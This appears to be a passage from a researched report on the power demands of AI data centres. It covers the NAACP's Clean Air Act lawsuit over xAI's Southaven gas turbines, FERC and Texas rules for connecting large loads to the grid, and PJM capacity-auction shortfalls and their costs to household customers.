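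The permanent plant gives some idea of how much a permit can reduce emissions. Its limit is 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for 1,200 MW, about a tenth as much per megawatt as the NAACP's estimate for the first 27 turbines, which is 1,700 tons for 495 MW. The plant's limit is still well above the threshold for a major source, and the NAACP (2026) asked the state to refuse the permit and complained that officials hurried the decision. Emails between staff at the EPA and the state agency mention a "rush to get this permit finalized".

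### The lawsuit and the Justice Department

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter if regulators do not. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch gave notice in February 2026 that they intended to sue, and filed suit against xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April. They want the court to stop the turbines from running without permits, order better pollution controls and impose penalties. In May they asked for a preliminary injunction, which would halt the alleged violations while the case continues. The claims concern only the Southaven plant, but the complaint cites the Memphis turbines as evidence that xAI had run turbines without permits before.

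On 15 June the U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking the court to let the federal government join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. The department argued that because the EPA enforces the Clean Air Act, the government can end a private suit brought under it. It also called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". In a sworn statement supporting the motion, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to serve national security purposes. The Pentagon has a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also asked the court to end the case.

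Judge Debra Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but could not dismiss it. She found that Congress meant to let people sue even if federal and state governments chose not to enforce the law. The government had tried to appeal in September, before she ruled, and the Fifth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP itself, again asking for a declaration that it can end the suit.

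xAI's own motion to dismiss failed on 30 October. The company had argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, that the turbines were mobile, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional because only the executive branch may enforce federal law. Brown rejected all three arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). On the constitutional point, she reasoned that citizens who sue in their own name over harm to themselves are not using the government's power.

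xAI had also said that it relied on Mississippi's letter. Brown accepted that the state agency had "fairly notified" the company of its view but held that the court did not have to follow it, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported. The letter could still help xAI argue for a smaller penalty, because judges may consider whether a company tried in good faith to comply.

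The October rulings did not decide whether xAI broke the law or order it to turn anything off. But the company's position in this court is weak, because it never applied for permits for the first 27 turbines and has now lost the argument that they are mobile. Its best remaining chance may be at the Fifth Circuit, which has not yet ruled on the exemption or on the government's power to end the case. If the case lasts until July 2027, xAI may have removed the last temporary turbine before any order to stop takes effect, leaving mainly penalties in dispute.

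### Evidence on pollution

The NAACP's figure of 1,700 tons is an estimate of what the turbines could emit, not a measurement taken at the exhaust stacks. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) puts the enlarged plant's potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Earthjustice is one of two groups representing the NAACP, so these figures also come from one side of the case.

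Actual emissions are lower than potential emissions when turbines stand idle. A thermal camera on an aircraft showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running on 31 October 2025. This is only one observation, but it illustrates why potential emissions are a poor guide to what people nearby breathed on a given day. Potential emissions are still the correct figure for deciding whether the plant needed a permit.

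Air monitors in Memphis and DeSoto County, where Southaven lies, have recorded ozone above the federal limit in recent years, according to the NAACP. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone, which aggravates asthma and other lung diseases. High-ozone days in the county have been increasing since 2019, long before the turbines arrived, so the readings don't measure how much xAI has added, but they indicate that the area already had little margin for a large new source of pollution. DeSoto County is still officially classified as meeting the standard. If the EPA changed that status, the next large plant there would face stricter permit rules.

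xAI's consultants told the state in November 2025 that the smaller turbines, a model called the SMT-130, were running with selective catalytic reduction. This equipment uses a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. The larger ones used water injection, which cools the flame so that less of the pollutant forms. The NAACP accepts that the SMT-130s have catalytic equipment but points out that 13 of the 27 turbines do not, and estimates that the best controls could cut those turbines' nitrogen oxides by 90% or more. In July 2026 the company agreed to monitor emissions, according to Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*. Data from the stacks could eventually settle part of the argument, although they would come too late to show what the plant emitted in its first year.

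According to Earthjustice, the nearest homes are half a mile from the plant and an elementary school is a mile away. Residents also complain about noise. Gaffney describes a constant drone inside nearby houses despite a $7 million sound wall, and one mother said the noise kept her children awake.

Supporters point to the investment, which SuperTalk Mississippi puts at $20 billion for one Southaven data centre. In 2025 the Memphis city council voted to spend a quarter of the city property tax from xAI on neighbourhoods within five miles. The spending may compensate some people near Colossus 1 or 2, but the Southaven residents who live beside the turbines are in a different city and state.

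### What other builders can copy

In January 2026 the EPA issued new emission standards for gas turbines, with a separate category for temporary ones. Temporary turbines can stay at a site for up to 24 months and have a looser limit on nitrogen oxides than many permanent turbines. The change should help builders that need power for a year or two before their grid connection is ready, because they may be able to meet the federal standard without catalytic equipment.

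The new category does not remove the need for a permit. It belongs to the standards for stationary sources, so it does not support treating a turbine on a trailer as mobile. A builder whose turbines could together emit 250 tons a year would still need a major-source permit before construction, and that permit could require tighter controls than the standard does. It is safer to accept binding limits that keep emissions below the threshold. The permit for Colossus 1 does this with an 87-ton limit, although xAI obtained it only after running other turbines there without a permit.

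Brown's rulings do not bind courts in other states, and a builder elsewhere might still find a regulator willing to write a letter like Mississippi's. Lenders may be less willing to rely on one, because they now know a judge can disregard it. A company as rich as SpaceX can take that risk more easily than a developer that has to borrow most of its money.

Penalties alone may not deter a rich company. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, xAI could owe about $3.4 million a day. A data centre using the 495 MW from those turbines would bring in about $13.6 million a day, on Cleanview's lower estimate. An order to shut the turbines down would cost xAI far more than the penalties, unless the permanent plant was ready to replace them.

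## Federal and Texas rules for connecting very large users to the grid

xAI brought gas turbines to Southaven because the grid could not supply its data centres soon enough. Most developers still want a grid connection, even many with their own power plants, because a plant needs repairs and sometimes fails. Regulators have been rewriting the rules for getting one. Texas passed a law for very large users, Senate Bill 6, in June 2025. A year later FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered six regional grid operators to defend their rules or change them, and it is now considering their replies.

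### Why a connection takes so long

Before a utility connects a large campus, engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the network. They check whether any line or transformer would overload and whether the voltage would stay within limits, including after a line or power plant fails. If they find a problem, they list the upgrades that would solve it, such as a second transformer or a new line. The utility must then get permits, buy equipment and build the upgrades before it can offer firm service, which it has to supply at all times.

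Speculative requests slow down connection studies because each study's result depends on who else is connecting. Suppose a line has 600 MW to spare and two developers each ask for 500 MW. The first needs no upgrade, but the second needs a new line. If the first drops out, the second no longer needs the new line, and the engineers have to repeat its study. A speculative request can therefore delay a real project by months.

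PJM has no queue for large loads. Developers apply to the utility that owns the local transmission lines, and PJM relies on utilities to report the growth they expect. Twelve utilities presented forecasts of new large loads in September 2026, and PJM now checks how likely the projects are to go ahead, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). PJM's independent market monitor wanted a queue in which a data centre would wait until there was enough generation and transmission to serve it. It filed a complaint with FERC in November 2025, but FERC denied it, the trade publication RTO Insider reported.

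The route a project takes also affects who pays for the upgrades, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). A customer that formally requests new transmission service from PJM pays the full cost of upgrades needed only because of its request. If a data centre instead becomes an ordinary retail customer, the local utility plans the upgrades and spreads their cost over everyone in its transmission zone. For the largest regional lines, PJM divides half the cost among all its zones in proportion to their peak demand and the other half according to which zones use the line.

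Buckeye Power, an Ohio cooperative that pays some of these charges, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in Dominion's zone, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. That is about $1.2 billion per gigawatt of growth, compared with the Abilene campus's cost of about $26 billion per gigawatt of site demand. Data-centre owners could evidently afford to pay for the upgrades if the rules required it.

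### When data centres leave the grid together

Large loads can also drop off the grid suddenly, a risk that older connection rules did not address. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected themselves after a damaged line failed to reconnect automatically several times, causing six voltage dips in less than a minute and a half. According to a 2025 incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes the grid's reliability standards, the backup systems at many data centres count such dips. After three within a minute, they switch the building to its own supply until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand.

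Grid operators have long kept reserves for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they had less reason to plan for an equally large drop in demand. On 22 July 2026, a routine disturbance led data centres in PJM to move nearly 3.9 GW of demand to their own generators, more than two and a half times as much as in 2024. It was the largest such event in PJM's history, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). PJM kept the grid running safely, but a bigger event could cause a blackout.

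In November PJM asked FERC to approve rules that would keep data centres connected through such disturbances. FERC had already set deadlines for national reliability standards in July, according to *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* (Howland, 2026). Changing the settings on backup equipment is probably part of the solution. It would cost far less than a new power line, but owners would have to accept slightly more risk to their computers.

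### Amazon's data centre at a nuclear plant

A developer can try to avoid network upgrades by placing the data centre beside a power plant that supplies it directly, which is called co-location. In March 2024 Talen Energy sold Amazon a campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for $650 million. Amazon planned to use up to 960 MW there. Talen's connection agreement allowed it to supply 300 MW to the campus, and PJM asked FERC to approve an increase to 480 MW.

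Two utility groups, AEP and Exelon, argued that the data centre would still depend on the grid to keep the plant's voltage and frequency steady but would pay no transmission charges. They said other customers could pay up to $140 million a year more. Talen replied that the data centre would not use the grid, because equipment would disconnect it if the plant stopped. Other buyers would also lose the nuclear plant's output, in a region that was running short of supply.

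FERC rejected the new agreement by two votes to one in November 2024. It ruled that PJM had not shown why this project needed special terms, and so left open whether a co-located data centre should pay for the grid. In June 2025 Talen and Amazon agreed on a larger deal, for up to 1,920 MW, under which Amazon would take the power through the ordinary grid and pay transmission charges. The objectors had in effect won, but other developers still had no clear rules. FERC had opened a broader case on co-location in PJM in February 2025.

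### The Energy Secretary's proposal

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely used power to propose a national rule to FERC. A secretary can make FERC consider a proposal, but the commission is independent and decides what to adopt. Wright's would have covered loads above 20 MW, a low threshold that would include many factories as well as data centres. FERC asked for comments on several of his ideas:

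- whether loads that agree to cut their use should get faster studies, perhaps within 60 days
- whether a large load should pay the full cost of its upgrades, and whether it should get credits back over time
- how to protect reliability when an existing power plant leaves the grid partly or wholly to serve a new customer

If a data centre paid $1 billion for a line and recovered the money through credits over 20 years, other customers would eventually pay for much of the line. The data centre would still bear the loss if it closed early.

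Wright wanted a final decision by the end of April 2026, but FERC announced that month that it would act in June. In the meantime, it decided the PJM case.

### What PJM has to offer

On 18 December 2025 FERC unanimously found PJM's co-location rules unjust and unreasonable because they did not specify what service a data centre had to buy. Under those rules, transmission owners treated similar projects differently, and data centres could benefit from the grid without paying for it, according to *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). FERC told PJM to keep its full network service and add three others. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (National Law Review, 2026) details the further terms FERC settled on 18 June 2026.

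| Service | What the data centre gets | What it pays for | When PJM can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network service | Grid supply for its whole demand, once upgrades are ready | Transmission for its whole demand | In an emergency, along with other firm customers |
| Interim network service (new) | Grid supply before the upgrades are ready, then automatic conversion to full service | Administration, grid-support services and congestion costs, among other charges | Before any firm customer, if lines or supply run short |
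| Firm contract demand (new) | A fixed amount of grid power, reserved for at least a year | Transmission and generating capacity for that amount, and some support services for its whole demand | On the same terms as full network service |
| Non-firm contract demand (new) | Grid power for short periods when the lines have room | Transmission at a lower rate, with no capacity charge, and some support services for its whole demand | Before any firm customer, if lines or supply run short |

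The support services include regulation, which balances supply and demand from second to second, and black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout.

Suppose a 500 MW data centre has a 400 MW power plant beside it. The owner could reserve 100 MW of firm contract demand and rely on the plant for the rest. If the plant failed, automatic equipment would have to limit the data centre's grid draw to 100 MW. The owner could buy non-firm service to cover the gap if the lines had spare capacity. PJM wanted to allow non-firm service only while the on-site plant was out of action, but FERC required it to sell the service whenever capacity was available.

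Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *FERC directs PJM to facilitate faster integration of large electric loads* explains that non-firm service carries no capacity charge because PJM would not need to plan generating capacity for the other 400 MW. The owner would save about $39 million a year at the 2025/26 capacity price of $269.92 per megawatt-day. But 400 MW of AI computing could earn about a hundred times as much, on the Cleanview estimate that helped explain xAI's hurry. The main attraction of these services for an AI company is therefore opening earlier. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* makes a similar point about the interim service, which lets a campus start before its upgrades are complete.

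That advantage depends on when the services become available. PJM proposed to start them on 1 June 2029, which would be too late for a campus opening in 2028. PJM has to change its capacity market and software first, but FERC asked whether it could offer at least some of the services sooner.

FERC also accepted rules to prevent abuse, including one that bars a customer from moving from firm to non-firm contract demand for five years and requires 42 months' notice. This stops a data centre from dropping its reservation when capacity prices rise, after PJM has already bought capacity for it. A customer that takes more power than it reserved will pay a penalty based on twice the firm rate. A customer that ignores two orders to cut its use will lose the service.

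#### Behind-the-meter generation

An older rule gave large users another way to reduce their bills. PJM's transmission charge works roughly like this:

transmission charge = local rate × customer's demand at the zone's peak

Utilities could previously subtract behind-the-meter generation from that demand without limit. If a 500 MW data centre's own plant supplied 450 MW at the peak, the utility counted only 50 MW, although the data centre might need all 500 MW from the grid the next day. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that the rule was meant for small installations such as rooftop solar. FERC now limits the subtraction to 50 MW per location, so the same data centre would count as 450 MW unless it chose one of the new services. Existing users have a three-year transition, and some contracts in place by 18 December 2025 can stay under the old rule until they expire.

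FERC has not fully resolved the dispute that began with Amazon. A data centre can reserve 0 MW of grid power and still rely on the grid to keep its power plant synchronised. The commission found too little evidence to justify a separate charge for that benefit and invited parties to propose one later. According to Wilson and colleagues, Commissioner Judy Chang warned that costs could still shift to other customers.

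### Six orders instead of one national rule

On 18 June 2026, FERC opened six separate cases, one for each grid operator it regulates, instead of adopting Wright's national rule. Chairman Laura Swett said this would be faster. The orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, but *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes them as keeping the operators on a "short leash". The orders do not cover utilities outside the six regions, including those in much of the Southeast and West.

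FERC raised five issues, though not every one applies to every operator:

- slow or unclear procedures for applying and studying large loads
- costs that shift to other customers, and too little information about upgrade costs
- missing rules for co-location and behind-the-meter generation
- a lack of services for customers willing to cut their use
- no proper way to study a new power plant together with a large load near it

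In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new site of at least 50 MW connected at more than 69 kilovolts. It considered 60 to 90 days reasonable for a study. Applicants would pay a non-refundable fee, make larger commitments as the study progressed and disclose similar requests made elsewhere. FERC also wanted PJM to consider quicker ways of increasing the capacity of existing lines, such as better conductors or limits that rise in cool or windy weather. A trade group for these technologies told the commission that installing them often takes one to three years.

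FERC cited the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, as an example. In January 2026 FERC had approved the operator's 90-day studies for large loads and a quick process for connecting power plants that serve a large load no more than two substations away. In June it approved a non-firm service that a data centre can use for up to seven years while it arranges firm supply. The time limit is meant to stop developers relying on spare grid capacity indefinitely.

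### Who has authority over the connection

FERC regulates interstate transmission, and the states regulate retail sales. Both can claim authority over a data centre's connection to the grid, because the data centre is a retail customer but often connects directly to a transmission line.

Supporters of state authority argue that connecting a retail customer is part of serving it. National Law Review reported that several parties in the PJM case wanted FERC to leave state commissions in charge of data centres that sit behind a generator's meter or contract directly with a generator. Supporters of federal authority point out that FERC already regulates how power plants connect to transmission lines, and that a 1 GW data centre can strain the same lines as a 1 GW power plant.

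In June, FERC claimed narrower authority than Wright had proposed. It reasoned that the study of a large load directly affects rates that only FERC can regulate, because the study determines which upgrades the network needs and customers pay for those upgrades through interstate transmission rates. FERC's claim covers the utility or other company that requests transmission service for the data centre, or the data centre itself where a state allows it to buy transmission separately. States still control the terms of retail sales, which companies may sell power, and where the data centre is built.

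This division of authority seems reasonable, since no single state can judge how a campus will affect a network covering 13 states. But a utility may use the same study to connect a retail customer and to plan its transmission lines. If a state sets one deadline or fee for that study and FERC sets another, a court may have to decide which applies.

On 9 October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to make large loads without matching new generation accept cuts to their power supply. The commission found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM would have imposed these cuts, whereas customers choose the non-firm services that FERC approved. The decision leaves states with more responsibility for making data centres bring their own power.

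### The operators' replies

The six operators originally had until 17 August to respond, but could ask for up to 90 more days. Five filed reforms in November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed to study new power plants and large loads together in one year instead of two. It would also require earlier financial commitments to discourage speculative projects, and add new services for large loads (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

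A joint study makes sense when a power plant and a data centre are close together, because the plant may remove the need for a line. But a year is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for studying a load. PJM will have to persuade the commission that settling the power supply at the same time justifies a slower study. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

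### Texas Senate Bill 6

FERC has little authority over the ERCOT grid, so Texas did not have to settle the same argument over jurisdiction. Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, and the state utility commission and ERCOT have been turning it into detailed rules.

| Subject | FERC's June 2026 order to PJM | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Preliminary findings that PJM had to answer | State law |
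| Threshold | 50 MW suggested | 75 MW |
| Application fee | Non-refundable, amount left open | At least $100,000 for the first study |
| Disclosure | Similar pending requests | Similar requests in Texas, and large backup generators |
| Studies | 60 to 90 days suggested | Requests studied in groups |
| Emergencies | Equipment that lets PJM disconnect the load remotely | Large users must cut demand or run backup generators if ordered |

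A $100,000 fee may discourage applicants with no land or financing, but a company planning a campus worth billions could easily apply in five places for $500,000. The disclosure rule addresses duplicate applications more directly by requiring a developer to report any other request in Texas that could lead it to change or withdraw its application. This helps ERCOT avoid counting the same campus twice, but the rule does not cover sites in other states, such as Oklahoma or Ohio. Texas also requires evidence of land control and a financial commitment, which should deter speculators more than the fee does.

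The emergency rules reflect the February 2021 winter storm, which shut down power plants and led ERCOT to order blackouts of up to 20,000 MW. Large users that connect after 2025 must be ready for the utility to cut them off during forced blackouts. If a site has backup generators that can meet at least half its demand, ERCOT can also order it to run them or reduce its use in an emergency. A data centre with enough diesel generators could keep its computers running while freeing grid power for homes. Texas requires large new users to help in an emergency, whereas PJM's non-firm services are voluntary.

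Texas also has rules for a data centre that wants to take power directly from an existing plant. ERCOT studies the effect on supply, and the commission has up to 180 days to approve the arrangement, refuse it or attach conditions, such as requiring the plant to supply the grid during a shortage. Without such rules, a data centre could pay every transmission charge and still take an existing plant away from other customers. The dispute over Amazon raised this problem, and FERC's new service terms only partly solve it.

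On 18 June 2026, the same day as FERC's orders, the Texas commission approved a new way to study connection requests, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026). ERCOT will assess eligible projects of 75 MW or more together in "Batch Zero" and divide the available capacity among them. This avoids some of the repeated studies that result from assessing projects one at a time. ERCOT expected to begin in summer 2026 and to accept applications for the next batch a year later. A developer that missed Batch Zero may therefore wait a long time for its study to start.

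### How much new load could fit if it accepted cuts

Power systems must be large enough for their busiest hours, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University estimated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) how much new demand could use it. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 areas that account for 95% of the country's peak. They treated the highest past demand in summer and winter as each area's limit and added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went over the limit, the new load had to give up the excess. They then increased the load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly energy:

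curtailment rate = energy given up in a year ÷ energy used at full power all year

If a new 5 GW load connects in an area with a limit of 100 GW, total demand might exceed that limit in 40 hours a year, by 2 GW on average. The new load would then lose 80 gigawatt-hours out of a possible 43,800, a curtailment rate of about 0.2%.

The Duke researchers found room for 76 GW of new load nationwide at a curtailment rate of 0.25%, 98 GW at 0.5% and 126 GW at 1%. At the lowest rate, the energy given up each year equals 22 hours of complete shutdown. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours a year, last 1.7 hours on average and usually affect less than half of the new load.

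Cutting power use looks likely to cost an AI company little. At $10 million of revenue per megawatt a year, a 0.25% cut would cost $25,000 per megawatt, while opening a year earlier would bring in the whole $10 million. The company might avoid even the $25,000 loss by using batteries or generators, although air permits can limit how long generators run. It could also slow some of its computers. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the software company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours. The result is encouraging, but a campus with hundreds of thousands of GPUs and paying customers would be harder to manage.

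Smith and colleagues' central forecast implies about 52 GW of additional average data-centre demand between 2024 and 2030, well below the national total of 76 GW. But the Duke method compares demand with past peaks and does not check whether the lines could carry the power or the plants would be running. Spare capacity in one region may be useless to a campus in another. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, FERC Focus on Large Load Challenges at Tech Conference* (2026) explains that owners usually repair plants and lines in spring and autumn, when demand is low, and that near-constant demand from data centres makes this harder. Cuts that average 1.7 hours can also last much longer during a severe winter storm.

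The estimate is therefore better read as an upper range for what flexible demand could do than as capacity ready for use. Even if all of it were available, it would fall short of forecast growth in PJM, where developers most want to build. The estimate includes 18 GW in PJM at a curtailment rate of 0.5%, while PJM's 2025 forecast had data centres adding 30 GW to its peak between 2024 and 2030.

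## The PJM capacity shortfall and its cost to other customers

PJM, where developers most want to build, is short of power plants as well as power lines. It could not buy enough generating capacity for the year starting in June 2027 or the year after, and both times the price, which households and other businesses also pay, reached the highest level FERC allowed.

### One price for every buyer

PJM's capacity auction pays power plants to be available in a future year. PJM calculates how much capacity it needs by forecasting that year's highest demand and adding a reserve. Plant owners and customers willing to cut their use when asked then offer capacity at a price. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every accepted seller gets the same price, which rises steeply when offers fall short of the need.

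Suppose existing plants offer 105,000 MW at up to $100 per MW-day, and any further capacity costs $300. If PJM needs 105,000 MW, the price is $100 and customers pay $3.8 billion a year. If new data centres add 6,000 MW of demand, the price rises to $300 for all 111,000 MW, and the yearly cost rises to $12.2 billion. The data centres pay about $660 million of that. Everyone else pays $11.5 billion, three times as much as before, for the same capacity.

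The single price gives plant owners little reason to ask for more than their costs. A high price should also attract new plants that eventually bring it down, but only if developers can build in time. PJM normally holds its auction more than three years ahead of the period it covers. Delays have cut that gap to about 23 months, while a new gas turbine can take five to seven years to arrive. In the meantime, a high price mainly increases the income of existing plants.

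The latest auction price was $325 per MW-day. For a household that PJM counts at 3 kW of peak demand, the sum is

$325 × 365 days = $118,625 per MW a year

$118,625 × 0.003 MW = about $356 a year

At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, the same household's capacity would have cost about $32. The actual charge may be lower than $356. PJM discounts each plant's capacity for the risk that it will be unavailable when needed, and buys about 0.94 MW of this discounted capacity per megawatt of peak demand, which would reduce the charge to $335. Customers whose utility owns its plants or has bought power under long contracts are also partly protected from the auction price.

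### The July 2026 auction

On 14 July 2026 PJM (2026) announced that it had bought 138,318 MW of capacity for the year from June 2028. Utilities that arrange their own supply committed another 10,864 MW. The total was 6,831 MW less than PJM needs to meet its standard of no more than one shortage in ten years. PJM would therefore have smaller reserves if plants failed during a cold spell or a heatwave, though this does not make blackouts certain.

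The prices and reserves in this table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The last column is based on estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Total at that price | Reserve margin (target) | Part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% (17.7%) | No estimate |
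| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% (17.8%) | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% (18.6%) | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% (20.0%) | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% (20.0%) | $6.3 billion |

The last three auction prices were set by a cap. Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, complained to FERC about PJM's prices in December 2024, and a settlement the next month led to upper and lower price limits for two auctions. PJM later extended the limits to two more. According to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*, the July price would have been $554.72 without the cap, and higher around Chicago. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more. Shapiro's office estimates that the cap saved an average Pennsylvania household about $207, not far from the $252 from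 the 3 kW calculation.

Without the cap, customers would have paid an extra $13.3 billion in July's auction and still been short of capacity, because sellers offered only 1,277 MW more than PJM accepted, less than a fifth of the shortfall. Critics argue that the cap discourages the investment PJM needs, and PJM itself warns that a cap can reduce supply. The effect on plants not yet planned is harder to judge, because a developer deciding today whether to order a turbine cares about prices in the 2030s.

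So far, high prices have attracted little new supply. The July auction secured 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, compared with 2,669 MW two auctions earlier. Most of the increase in capacity came from better reliability ratings for existing plants, coal plants that had switched to gas, and plants that had sat out the previous auction. Constellation, which owns many nuclear plants, will receive about $2.24 billion for the year. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy concluded that the system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

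### Rerunning the auctions without data centres

Monitoring Analytics has access to the offers that sellers actually made. To estimate the effect of data centres, it removes their existing and forecast demand from PJM's forecast, leaves the offers alone and clears the auction again. The cost it attributes to data centres is then

cost due to data centres = actual charges − charges in the rerun

For 2028/29, charges fell by $6.3 billion in the rerun, from $16.4 billion to $10.1 billion. Over four auctions, data centres accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion in charges, or 46.2%, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The $29.4 billion is the increase in what all buyers pay, including data centres, rather than the amount other customers pay on data centres' behalf.

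Data-centre demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 MW for the 2025/26 auction to 21,470 MW for 2028/29, yet the estimated cost of that demand fell by a third. The cap explains part of the fall, because it limits the actual charges but would matter less in a rerun of the auction with lower demand. The auctions would also have become more expensive without data centres, rising from about $5.4 billion for 2025/26 to nearly twice that for 2028/29.

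Customers are also paying for demand that does not exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres was for sites that were not yet built, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so some of this is unavoidable. But if those data centres open late or never open, customers will have paid higher prices partly because of a forecasting error.

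The reruns are good evidence of what each auction would have cost with the same offers and less demand, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if the data-centre boom had never begun. With lower prices, owners would probably have closed more old plants, which would have pushed the price back up somewhat. Removing 21 GW of any other demand, such as electric heating, would have lowered the price by about as much. Singling out data centres is still reasonable because they account for most of the recent growth in demand, but the monitor's figure also includes data centres that opened long before the boom.

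When the monitor published its first reruns of the 2025/26 auction, PJM (2024) did not dispute the results but disagreed mainly about how to interpret them. Those reruns, including Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024), tested causes other than data centres. PJM had begun to rate plants more strictly for their performance in extreme weather, which reduced the capacity that many gas plants could sell. Generating capacity in PJM's region also fell by about 5 GW between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions. These changes help explain why the 2028/29 auction would have cost more than four times as much as the 2024/25 auction even without data centres.

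Data centres also contribute to some of the supply-side causes. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes that year's shortage to data centre growth and "global supply chain friction". Data centres that build their own gas plants compete for turbines with plants that would supply the grid. Uncertain demand also discourages investment, because a developer has little reason to build a plant for a campus that may go elsewhere. New Jersey's utility regulator found in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026) that investors were wary because nobody knew how much demand would arrive and PJM kept considering changes to its market.

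### From the wholesale price to the household bill

Capacity is only one part of the cost of wholesale power. In the first half of 2026 that cost averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in PJM, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Energy accounted for about 61% of the increase and capacity for 34%. Much of the increase came from January, when the average reached $191.

Through July, data centres added $10.48 per MWh through the capacity market, or 9% of the wholesale price, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $105 if its supplier passed on the whole amount. The figure excludes any effect on energy prices and transmission charges. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, believes that data centres have raised both, so their total effect is probably more than 9%. The 9% is easily confused with the 46% that data centres account for in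 the capacity market.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that retail electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, tended to fall in the states where demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024, which seems at first to contradict the monitor. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, was among them. The researchers found that the cost of replacing old local networks, storms and wildfires, and gas prices were stronger causes of rising bills.

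The fall in prices is consistent with the instrumental-variable estimate that data centres lowered household rates by 6% over the same years. Neither finding conflicts with the reruns, because PJM's first very expensive delivery year began only in June 2025. In 2024/25 PJM still had a reserve margin above its target, so new customers could share the cost of existing plants. Now that the margin is five percentage points below target, another gigawatt of demand requires new generating capacity. The Berkeley work is therefore good evidence against blaming data centres for bills before 2025, but weak evidence about PJM today.

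Federal forecasts suggest that data centre demand may have little effect on energy prices in PJM, as distinct from capacity prices. Energy Central's *Data center demand spike could drive 79% ERCOT North price hike* relays an EIA scenario in which very high demand would raise wholesale prices by 79% in northern Texas by 2027, but by only 4 to 5% in most other regions, including PJM. PJM can import power from its neighbours and has more fossil-fuel plants to run. Household bills will also differ within PJM. When capacity prices rose again in July 2025, PJM (2025) noted that they had fallen in two zones, where some customers might pay less.

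### A one-time purchase of new supply

On 16 January 2026 the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and governors from PJM's region issued a joint statement of principles. They asked PJM to hold a special auction that would offer new power plants 15 years of guaranteed revenue, and to charge the cost to data centres that had neither brought their own supply nor agreed to accept power cuts. An ordinary capacity auction fixes the price for only one year, which is little help to a developer who needs a bank to finance a plant for decades.

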